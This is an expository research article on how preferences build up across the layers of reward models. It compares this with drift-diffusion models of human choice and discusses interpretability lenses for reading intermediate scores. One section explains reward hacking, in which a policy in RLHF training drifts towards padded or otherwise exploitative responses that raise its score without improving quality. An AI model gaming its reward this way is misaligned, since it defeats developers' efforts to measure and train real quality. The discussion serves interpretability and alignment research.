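# How Preferences Form Across the Layers of Reward Models, and Whether Evidence-Accumulation Models Describe It

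## What is a reward model, and how could a preference build up inside it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then use it in place of those people. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the "policy" in this role, so that its responses get higher scores.

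Developers train a separate reward model for practical reasons. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. Annotators also could not keep up with a policy that produces new responses at every training step. Developers use the reward model for other tasks too, such as picking the best of several candidate responses or filtering training data.

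The term "reward model" covers several designs. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token of a solution, whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning. An LLM judge is a language model that reads instructions for judging and gives its verdict in words. These designs differ in what their last layer outputs, so a finding about how one reaches its output may not apply to the others. "Reward model" without a qualifier means a model that gives one score to a whole response.

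### From comparisons to a score

Nobody gives the network a target score to imitate. Its training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label saying which response is better. To get from labels to scores, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength r, and that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

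P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average over all pairs of the Bradley–Terry loss:

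loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

The loss is 0.69 when a pair's scores are tied. It falls to 0.13 when the better response scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 when the worse response does. Training therefore changes the network mostly in response to pairs it still orders wrongly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the Bradley–Terry model does not imply that human values really are scalar or logistic.

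Both formulas depend only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A score of 4 is therefore good or bad only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. The meaningful quantity is the reward margin, the score of one response minus the score of the other.

In practice the offset between prompts carries some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used each of six reward models to select the top-scoring 30 percent of a pool of responses to many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. Between 23 and 50 percent of the selected responses changed, and the average human rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from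 0 to 4. Ratings also fell for the three models trained on pairwise preferences. So these models had learned something about which prompts attract good answers, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not require it. But that loss does not guarantee that the offset will be informative, and the margin is a much more reliable basis for studying why a model prefers one response to another.

### The score as a sum over layers

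Most reward models start out as transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which is 4,096 numbers long in many models with seven or eight billion parameters. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, rather than overwriting that vector.

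The residual stream is the vector that collects these updates at each token position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) with describing it as an accumulated sum. The updates differ a good deal in size. In Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary language model, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers past the middle, except the last few, change the stream much less relative to its length than earlier layers do.

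A language model ends in a matrix that turns the final vector into some 50,000 numbers, one for each token in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that matrix with a single column that yields one number, as *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post about a small reward model, explains. They then train the whole network on preference pairs. The column of weights is the reward direction, w. The score is the projection of the final state h onto it, plus a constant:

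r = w·h + b

Here h is the residual stream at the last token, after the last layer. The last token is the natural choice because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole response.

Since h is a sum and projection is linear, the score is a sum too. Write e for the embedding of the last token, a(ℓ) for what attention adds at layer ℓ, and m(ℓ) for what the MLP adds. With L layers,

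r = w·e + [w·a(1) + w·m(1)] + … + [w·a(L) + w·m(L)] + b

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for looking inside reward models, starts from this identity. It splits each score from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model with 32 layers, into 65 signed terms and the constant. Every term is in the same units as the reward, so one can measure how many points, for example, the MLP in layer 20 contributed.

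The margin between two responses is one response's sum minus the other's, so b cancels. If both responses end in the same end-of-text token, the embedding terms cancel too, so the margin starts from zero and comes entirely from the layers. For example, if the five layers of an invented network contribute −0.2, +0.5, +1.1, −0.4 and +2.0 to the margin, the running total is −0.2, 0.3, 1.4, 1.0, 3.0. This sequence is the trajectory of the preference. The reward lens applies the reward head to an intermediate layer to read such a subtotal from a real network.

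A reward model's computation resembles the drift-diffusion model of human choice, in which noisy evidence for one option or the other adds up over time until the total reaches a bound and the person chooses. The reward model's layers also run one after another, and each shifts a running total towards one response or the other.

The resemblance by itself is very little evidence that real preferences accumulate, which has to be tested empirically. The identity holds for any network with a residual stream and a linear head, including one whose layers contribute 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.0, which is not a gradual weighing of evidence. The layers are also not independent, since each computes its update from what earlier layers have added. An early layer might detect a calculation error and store that information in a direction at right angles to w, which leaves the running total unchanged. If a late layer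 then converted the information into score, the sum would credit the late layer with all of it. For this reason, Nadaf distinguishes a component's contribution from its causal effect, which can only be learned by changing the component and running the network again.

Transformers also complicate this sum by normalising the final state before the reward head. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. We can fold the gain into w, but the divisor depends on all the contributions together. Suppose the last layer adds a large vector at right angles to w, doubling the root mean square. Its own term in the sum is zero, but it halves the other layers' contributions.

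The usual remedy is to run the network to the end, record the scale, and treat it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a widely applied trick. It makes the sum exact for that response, but the sum doesn't reliably predict what would happen if a layer behaved differently, because the scale would change too. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found that in Chinchilla 70B, an ordinary language model, altering one component usually shifts the final scale only slightly, because the last layers dominate it. Treating the scale as constant is therefore less of a concern for early layers than for late ones. Each response in a preference pair also has its own scale, so even the two embedding terms may not cancel perfectly.

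Some reward models do not have a single reward direction. ArmoRM, the other model that Nadaf examines, computes 19 scores for different qualities and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt. The library approximates a single reward direction by averaging the 19 directions. For an LLM judge, the nearest equivalent to a reward direction is the difference between the vocabulary weights for the two possible verdicts, say "A" and "B".

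### Hacked preferences and reward exploitation

Suppose someone asks how many eggs are left when a farmer collects 16 and uses 7. One response reads "Nine." The other spends four paragraphs, with headings, restating the problem and explaining subtraction, then wrongly concludes that eight eggs are left. The short response is better. If a reward model scores the long one higher because it is long, the model has a hacked preference, which is a preference for the worse response caused by a feature that should not determine quality.

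The definition includes the cause of the wrong choice. A reward model may also choose the wrong answer because it cannot do the arithmetic, which is simply a mistake. To tell whether the cause was padding or arithmetic, one can remove the padding and compare "Nine." with "Eight." If the correct answer now scores higher, the padding caused the wrong choice.

Such preferences have an obvious source in the training data. Annotators chose longer responses more often, so the network can use length as a proxy for quality, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). The same happens with odder features. The small model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* penalised web addresses and scored a correct answer higher when "Thank you. No problem!" was added to it. A commenter on the post searched the training data and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained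 a web address, against 199 in which only the preferred response did. Penalising web addresses therefore favours the preferred response in most of these pairs, but still fails in many.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length under controlled conditions. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they produced a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model indifferent to padding should pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. None of the five reward models they tested did. An older one, built on the DeBERTa network, performed at chance when the answers were of similar length but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded, so its choices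 depended on length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. A hacked preference can therefore favor short answers as well as long ones, although the classic case is a padded wrong answer like the one in the egg example.

A hacked preference is a flaw in the reward model itself, and it exists even if no policy ever produces a response that triggers it. Reward exploitation occurs when a policy in training shifts towards responses that trigger hacked preferences, so its score rises without its answers becoming better. Lambert describes how, in a typical run of this kind, the reward keeps climbing while quality on other measures peaks and then declines. Developers commonly slow this process with a penalty for moving too far from the original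 language model.

The literature often uses "reward hacking" for both the flaw and its exploitation, and for other things too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several mechanisms under that name, including the exploitation of learned rewards and tampering with the environment in which a program runs. Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2022, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates: two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. The definition compares whole policies by their expected reward, so a single misjudged pair of responses is not enough to satisfy it.

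Counting a reward model's errors does not show how much harm they will cause when a policy is trained on it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified class of policies that errors about responses the policy rarely produces at the start have a negligible effect on training. Some errors even help. If a mediocre response is more likely at the start than the best one, the policy can get stuck on it, and a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score can help the policy get past it. The proofs assume a single prompt and exact gradients, so we can be more confident that harmful, harmless and helpful errors exist than about where the boundaries between them lie in real training.

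The sum over layers lets us ask three questions about real networks. The first is whether the margin grows in many modest steps, as the comparison with accumulating evidence suggests, or mostly at once. The second is whether hacked preferences form at different layers from sound ones, perhaps because length is easier to compute than correctness. If they do, the third is whether someone tracking the trajectories during training could notice that a policy has begun to exploit its reward model while the score still looks good.

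## What do evidence-accumulation models say about choices?

The drift-diffusion model is the standard evidence-accumulation model. In it, noisy evidence adds up until it reaches a bound, a process that *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) compares to a tug-of-war. The model predicts both which option people choose and how long they take.

The idea comes from statistics. In 1945 Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, a procedure for deciding between two hypotheses with as little data as possible. Suppose a bag holds either 60 percent red balls and 40 percent blue ones, or the reverse. Someone draws one ball at a time and puts it back. A red ball is 1.5 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so it adds log 1.5, about 0.41, to a running total. A blue ball subtracts the same amount. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation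 in a Laplace domain decision space*, give the general rule for hypotheses L and R and observations d₁, d₂ and so on:

log odds of L = log prior odds of L + Σ log [P(dᵢ | L) / P(dᵢ | R)]

If both hypotheses are equally likely at first, the total starts at zero. Someone who wants to be 95 percent sure stops when it passes log 19 (about 2.94) in either direction, which takes a lead of eight balls of one colour. The test then takes 37 draws on average and gives the right answer 96 percent of the time. Someone who fixed the number of draws in advance would need about 76 for the same accuracy, because they would keep drawing even after a clear early lead. According to *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* (Zhang, 2012), Wald's test gives the fastest decisions possible for any given error rate.

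The drift-diffusion model replaces the separate draws with a continuous stream. Over a short time dt, the accumulated evidence X changes by

dX = v dt + σ dW

The drift rate v is the average evidence for the first option per unit of time. The term dW is random noise with mean zero and variance dt, and σ (not the logistic function here) sets the size of the noise. The person chooses the first option when X reaches the bound +a and the second when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has wider bounds. X starts at zero unless the person already leans towards one option, in which case the starting point corresponds to the prior odds in Wald's test. The measured response time also includes non-decision time, which people spend taking in the options and pressing a button.

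The unit of evidence is arbitrary. Doubling a, v and σ together changes no prediction, so researchers have to fix one of them, and most set σ to 1.

### Accuracy and decision time

For a start at zero, the model gives simple formulas for the probability of choosing the first option and for the mean decision time, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, state for σ = 1:

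P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/σ²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/σ²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. When the drift is zero, the mean time is a²/σ².

The second formula follows from the first. At the moment of choice X is either +a or −a, so its average is a(2P − 1), which equals a·tanh(av/σ²). X grows by v per unit of time on average, so its average at the moment of choice is also v times the mean decision time. Setting these two expressions equal and dividing by v gives the second formula.

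With σ = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Drift v | First option chosen, a = 1 | Mean time, a = 1 | First option chosen, a = 2 | Mean time, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

Stronger drift makes choices faster and more consistent, while wider bounds make them more consistent but slower. At a drift of 0.5, doubling the bound raises the share of choices for the first option from 73 to 88 percent and more than triples the decision time.

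In this simple form, the model predicts that right and wrong choices take equally long, but people's errors are typically slower. This mismatch held the model back for years, until Roger Ratcliff solved the problem in 1978 by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. If the drift is 0.5 on half the trials and 2 on the rest, with a = 1, most errors come from the trials with weak drift, which are also slower. Errors then take 0.90 time units on average and correct choices 0.67. In some experiments errors are faster than correct choices, which modellers explain by letting the starting point vary too. Each addition improves the fit but makes the model more flexible and so harder to refute.

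### Why choices alone cannot reveal accumulation

The formula for the choice probability has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry rule. Suppose the drift is proportional to the difference in value between two responses, so that v = c(r(A) − r(B)). Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2ac/σ²)(r(A) − r(B))))

The factor 2ac/σ² only sets the units in which r measures value. If the units make it equal to 1, the formula is exactly the Bradley–Terry rule. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for example, puts the bounds at ±½ and sets the drift equal to the reward difference, so no conversion is needed. With bounds at ±1, a one-point reward difference corresponds to a drift of 0.5, and both formulas give a 73 percent chance of choosing the higher-reward option.

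*Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) shows that the match is exact only for a person with no initial leaning. If X starts halfway to the upper bound, with a = σ = 1, the person chooses the first option 75 percent of the time when the two are equally good. Even with a drift of −0.5, which favours the second option, they choose the first 54 percent of the time. The logistic curve also depends on the bounds. Someone who had to answer at a fixed time would produce a cumulative normal curve instead, although the two curves are so similar that telling them apart takes a great many choices.

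Choices that follow the Bradley–Terry rule are therefore not evidence of accumulation. A person could make such choices without accumulating evidence, by forming a single noisy impression of each response and picking the one that seems better. If the noise in these impressions follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic.

Response times can separate explanations that choices alone cannot. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of bound and drift, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) explains. A person with a bound of 1 and a drift of 1 therefore chooses the first option 88 percent of the time, and so does a person with a bound of 2 and a drift of 0.5. No number of choices could tell them apart, but the first person takes 0.76 time units on average and the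 second takes 3.05.

Close choices usually take longer than easy ones, and the single-impression account doesn't explain why. That pattern alone is fairly weak support for accumulation, because people might also look twice when the first impression is unclear. The drift-diffusion model makes much more specific predictions. It specifies the whole distribution of response times, including the long tail of slow choices, and it implies that asking people to hurry should mainly lower the bound and leave the drift unchanged. Zhang reports that the model has fitted both accuracy and response-time distributions in tasks ranging from memory retrieval to judging brightness.

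### Rival models

Most rivals of the drift-diffusion model also accumulate evidence, and many overlap with it. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analysed six models of two-way choice and showed that all but one can be reduced to the drift-diffusion model. To tell the rivals apart, researchers have to look at situations where their predictions differ.

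In a leaky accumulator, old evidence fades. The simplest version, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, adds one term to the equation:

dX = (v + λX) dt + σ dW

If λ is negative, the total decays towards zero as new evidence comes in, so late evidence counts for more than early evidence. If λ is positive, the total accelerates away from its balance point, and evidence that arrives after an early lead makes little difference. If λ is zero, the equation becomes the drift-diffusion model, which weighs early and late evidence equally until the total reaches a bound. Usher and McClelland's leaky competing accumulator gives each option its own total, which leaks and suppresses the other. Zhang explains that when leak and suppression are both strong compared with the noise, the difference between the two totals approximately follows the equation above, with λ equal to suppression minus leak.

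A leak also limits accuracy. Suppose an experimenter decides when people must answer, and people pick whichever option the total favours at that moment. With a drift of 0.5, σ = 1 and no leak or bounds, accuracy is 69 percent after one time unit, 84 percent after four and 98 percent after sixteen, and it continues towards 100. With λ = −1 it never exceeds 76 percent. People's accuracy does level off below 100 percent on hard tasks, but this doesn't prove there is a leak, because Ratcliff's varying drift can also produce a ceiling. Similarly, λ isn't necessarily positive when early evidence influences choices more than late evidence, because people who have already reached a bound ignore later evidence, which has the same effect.

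Race models replace the shared total with a separate accumulator for each option, and the first to reach a threshold wins. In the linear ballistic accumulator of Brown and Heathcote, each total rises in a straight line, and the only randomness is between trials. When two options both have strong support, an independent race predicts a fast choice because both accumulators rise quickly, while the drift-diffusion model predicts a slow one because the support for one option cancels the support for the other. A straight-line race also cannot treat early and late evidence differently within a trial, so it is poorly suited to experiments that vary the timing of evidence.

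Collapsing bounds change the stopping rule so that the person requires less evidence as time passes. This is sensible when some choices are nearly hopeless, because waiting for strong evidence on those wastes time. According to O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, this policy is optimal when the strength of the evidence varies unpredictably and is sometimes weak, or when there is a strict deadline. Constant bounds are optimal only in the simpler setting for which Wald designed his test.

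If the bounds collapse, slow choices should be less accurate than fast ones. With a drift of 0.5 and σ = 1, a choice made while the bound is at 1 is right 73 percent of the time, and one made after it has fallen to 0.5 is right 62 percent. With constant bounds and a constant drift, accuracy is the same at every response time. But drift that varies across trials again produces a similar pattern, because more of the slow choices come from trials with weak evidence.

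Hawkins and colleagues compared the two explanations by fitting both to several human and monkey datasets, and found that constant bounds with varying drift did better on most of them. O'Connell and colleagues are not convinced, because the comparison penalised the collapsing-bound models for their extra parameters and left out the simplest kind of collapse, a straight line. A later study found that adding a straight-line collapse to varying drift improved the model even after the penalty.

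The dispute arises from a wider problem, which is that different mechanisms can produce the same choices and response times once each has a few adjustable parameters. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for finding the moving bounds that make a diffusion model equivalent to a racing accumulator model. A good fit to behaviour is therefore much better evidence for the family of models than for any one member.

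O'Connell and colleagues recommend measuring the process inside the brain as well. They describe an experiment in which Hanks and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Under time pressure, activity for both options rose more steeply regardless of the evidence, which has the same effect as a collapsing bound. The researchers took the size of this effect from the recordings instead of fitting it to behaviour, and their model still predicted the monkeys' choices and response times well. This supports the model more strongly than a fit with free parameters would, although neuroscientists still disagree about whether the activity of single neurons ramps up gradually or jumps.

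### Response times in preference learning

Researchers who train models on human preferences have recently begun to use the drift-diffusion model to get more information out of each comparison. A choice shows which response someone prefers but very little about how strongly. The two formulas for accuracy and time supply the missing strength. If choices count as +1 and −1, then

v/a = (average choice) / (average decision time)

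Consistent, fast choices imply a strong preference. Li and colleagues use this relationship to estimate preferences and find that response times help most when preferences are strong. Nearly everyone then chooses the same option, so further choices add almost no information, but response times keep getting shorter as preferences strengthen.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) apply this idea to reward models in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. They prove that, for linear reward functions, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but polynomially when response times are added. Their experiments support the theory but use response times simulated with a drift-diffusion model, so the results show how well the method works if people decide this way.

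Echenique and colleagues use real response times to deal with disagreement between labellers. Suppose three people slightly prefer response A, with a drift of 0.5 each, and a fourth strongly prefers B, with a drift of 2. With a = σ = 1, the four choose A 55 percent of the time, even though their average drift favours B. The people who prefer A take almost twice as long to choose, so the imbalance shows up in the response times. The researchers tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They estimated the group's average preferences from random subsets of the data, without using information about who made each choice. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between their estimate and the target (1 means the same direction) was about 0.998, while the Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement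 is consistent but small, and choices about money are much simpler than choices between two long pieces of text.

In the one direct test on text so far, using response time as a sign of preference strength did not improve reward models. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained the models on MultiPref, a collection of comparisons between language-model responses by 227 crowdworkers. Using agreement between annotators instead raised the score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were misleading because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Reading time is probably another problem, since a long response takes longer to read however easy the choice is. Better data could change the result, but standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include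 response times.

All of this work uses the drift-diffusion model to describe the human labeller. The labeller's response time doesn't indicate whether the reward model's score builds up gradually or all at once. The reward model has no comparable response time, because it normally runs every layer regardless of how easy the comparison is.

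## How can a reward be read before the last layer?

Depth is the closest thing a reward model has to time, so if a preference builds up inside the model, the margins from layer to layer should behave like the running total in the drift-diffusion model. But the network produces a score only after its last layer. To get earlier scores, researchers have to convert intermediate states into scores, and their choice of method can shift the layer at which the model appears to decide by half the network's depth.

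### Applying the final head early

The language model GPT-2 uses an output matrix to give each token a score, called a logit. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied this matrix to the states after earlier layers and called this simple method the logit lens. The intermediate predictions were often wrong but sensible. For example, after the text "an aut", one early prediction was "oreceptor", while later layers produced the correct "oregressive".

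The reward lens does the same with the reward head and the state h(ℓ) at the last token after layer ℓ:

score at layer ℓ = w·h(ℓ) + b

margin at layer ℓ = w·(h_A(ℓ) − h_B(ℓ))

This margin is the running total from the sum over layers, so the lens gives the final margin the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The lens needs no training and requires one ordinary run of the network per response.

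Nadaf summarises each trajectory as a crystallisation depth, the fraction of the network after which the margin first reaches half its final value, with the same sign. The depth is undefined if the final margin is close to zero. The invented five-layer network from earlier has margins of −0.2, 0.3, 1.4, 1.0 and 3.0. Half the final margin is 1.5, which the margin first reaches at layer 5, so the depth is 1.0. The result here depends heavily on the threshold, since using 45 percent instead of 50 would give layer 3 and a depth of 0.6.

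Another measure is the depth at which the outcome stops changing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models by counting the layers after which the top prediction stays the same. In the five-layer example, the margin is positive from layer 2 onwards, so the preference settles at a depth of 0.4. A single number is therefore hard to interpret as a description of a trajectory without knowing which measure produced it.

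A head trained on final states need not work on earlier ones. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why it often does in GPT-2. Since layers only add to the stream, directions tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises large squared weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Two steps of 1.5 incur a penalty of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, while one step of 3 incurs a penalty of 9. Both reasons are weaker for a reward model. A language model's output matrix shapes every layer throughout training, but developers attach the reward head after the early layers have already learned to predict tokens, so there is little to make those layers write anything along w.

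The reward lens is also limited to the last token. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. At the second occurrence, "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers, although the network must have kept the word somewhere to copy it. The early layers had preserved it unusually well at its first occurrence. Similarly, a reward model might register an arithmetic error at the token where it occurs, but the reward lens would show nothing until attention carried that information to the last token, possibly many layers later.

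### Rotation and growth

Even at the last token, the reward lens can place a preference too late. Consider a network with four layers in which only two directions matter: the reward direction w and a direction u at right angles to it. Layer 2 works out which response is better and writes the result along u. Layer 4 rotates it onto w, by adding 3 along w and subtracting 3 along u. For one preference pair, the difference between the two responses' states then develops like this:

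| After layer | Difference along w (reward lens) | Difference along u | Margin from a readout fitted to each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The reward lens gives a crystallisation depth of 1.0. The last column comes from a tuned readout, which is trained on many pairs to find where each layer keeps the information that predicts the final score. At layer 2 it learns to read along u, so it gives a depth of 0.5. The tuned readout detects the comparison once it is finished, after layer 2, while the reward lens detects it only when it becomes a score, at layer 4. The reward lens is therefore very misleading here about when the preference formed.

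The second problem is growth. Suppose a network with 32 layers settles its preference in layer 1, and every later layer merely makes the whole state 20 percent larger. The angle between the state difference and w never changes. The margin k layers before the end is then the final margin divided by 1.2^k, and it equals half the final margin when

k = log 2 / log 1.2 ≈ 3.8

This puts the crystallisation depth at (32 − 3.8)/32 = 0.88, or 0.91 counting whole layers, because the margin is at 48 percent after layer 28 and 58 percent after layer 29. Yet the network has no late decision step. The depth depends only on the rate of growth. At 10 percent per layer it would be 0.77, and at 5 percent 0.56. This is a serious concern for real measurements because Nadaf also found depths around 0.9 in Skywork.

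Applying the final normalisation at every layer would remove the effect of growth. The root mean square in the divisor also grows by 20 percent per layer, so the growth cancels. The normalised margin would then be the same from layer 1 onwards, and the crystallisation depth would fall to 1/32. Nadaf's lens omits the normalisation at intermediate layers, but Nadaf reports that applying it everywhere hardly changes the crystallisation depths in practice. If so, growth alone cannot explain why the measured preferences appear late.

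That reply would be more convincing with figures, which Nadaf does not give. Nadaf also argues more generally that leaving out the normalisation affects only the magnitudes of the readings, which the library never compares across layers. But the library does compare them when it calculates the crystallisation depth, which sets an intermediate margin against half of the final one. The growing network shows how large the effect can be. Normalisation also does not correct for rotation, since it changes a state's length but not which direction holds the preference.

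### Fitting a readout to each layer

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens because the logit lens fails on many language models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers is often the input token. The logit lens also systematically gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. Belrose and colleagues argue that a sequence of predictions with this bias cannot represent a belief that responds to evidence, because a rational belief does not move in a direction predictable in advance.

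They trace the failures to two causes. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, which the logit lens leaves out. The way the network represents information also drifts with depth, often with a sharp change at the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for both by passing the state through an affine map, meaning a matrix A(ℓ) and a constant vector c(ℓ), before applying the final head:

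tuned lens at layer ℓ = logit lens applied to A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + c(ℓ)

Each layer gets its own map, which is trained while the network stays frozen. Training makes the prediction from that layer match the network's final prediction as closely as possible. Because the target is the network's output rather than the correct token, adding facts about language that the network lacks would not improve the match.

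For a scalar head this becomes much simpler. If we leave normalisation aside, the matrix and the reward direction merge into one vector:

w·(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + c(ℓ)) + b = v(ℓ)·h(ℓ) + d(ℓ)

In a model whose states each contain 4,096 numbers, a matrix with 16.8 million entries reduces to 4,096 weights and a constant. The constant cancels in the margin, so only the other correction, the change of direction, affects a preference pair.

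To fit this tuned readout, one would run the frozen reward model on a large set of preference pairs, recording the last-token states after every layer and the final margin. For each layer one would then choose the v(ℓ) that minimises

Σ [final margin − v(ℓ)·(h_A(ℓ) − h_B(ℓ))]² + λ|v(ℓ)|²

This is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. Fitting margins is better than fitting single scores, because a readout fitted to scores could do well by learning which prompts tend to get high scores. The penalty is necessary because with fewer than 4,096 pairs, an unpenalised regression could match the final margins perfectly even if the states were pure noise. For the same reason, a good fit is meaningful only on new prompts.

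A fitted trajectory shows how well each layer predicts the final margin. If a least-squares readout explains a share R² of the variance in final margins, the margins it gives are on average R² times the final ones, so a readout that gives half the final margin on average explains half the variance. A trajectory that climbs slowly therefore shows that the outcome becomes gradually more predictable with depth, which can happen without any quantity inside the network growing.

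It is unclear whether anyone has published a tuned readout for a scalar reward model. Nadaf's library does not include one. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) uses a tuned lens on LLM judges, where the target is the verdict. On easy comparisons, the verdict can be read at the same depth with the tuned lens as with the logit lens.

Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. Reward models are also fine-tuned language models, so it may be possible to reuse the lens matrices fitted to the original language model, instead of fitting new ones, and apply the reward head to their output. These matrices were not fitted to a reward, so they cannot have learned shortcuts for predicting it. However, they may discard information that matters for the reward but not for the next token, and reward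 training may change the network more than chat training does.

### How much difference the fitting makes

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, compared the two lenses at every layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. The figures below show how often each lens's top prediction was the correct next token, over 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text:

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
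|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding only) | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

After the first layer, the tuned lens is three times as accurate as the logit lens, but the two are equally accurate by the last layer. The tuned lens passes 10 percent accuracy at layer 3, and the logit lens only at layer 7. But they reach half their final accuracy at nearly the same point, layer 8 for the tuned lens and layer 9 for the logit lens, and both improve fastest at layers 8 to 10. In this model, the choice of lens strongly affects the accuracy measured in early layers but hardly affects where most of the progress seems to happen. A reward model could behave differently, especially since its reward head was added late in training.

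In the first row, no layer has run yet, so the state at a token contains only that token and its position. The tuned lens still predicts the next token correctly 3.5 percent of the time, because its map has learned which tokens tend to follow which. At least part of the tuned lens's advantage therefore comes from the map rather than from the network's layers.

The same thing could happen with a tuned readout of a reward model, and it would be harder to notice. Suppose a reward model scores answers by their completeness, which it works out at layer 25, and ignores length. Longer answers are usually more complete, so length differences have a correlation of 0.6 with the final margins. If the state at layer 3 reflects length, a readout there will explain 36 percent of the variance in those margins. When the model compares a long, incomplete answer with a short, complete one, the tuned trajectory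 will favour the long answer at layer 3 and switch to the short one around layer 25. This is a serious error for research on whether hacked preferences form early, because the model will appear to have overcome an early preference for length that it never had.

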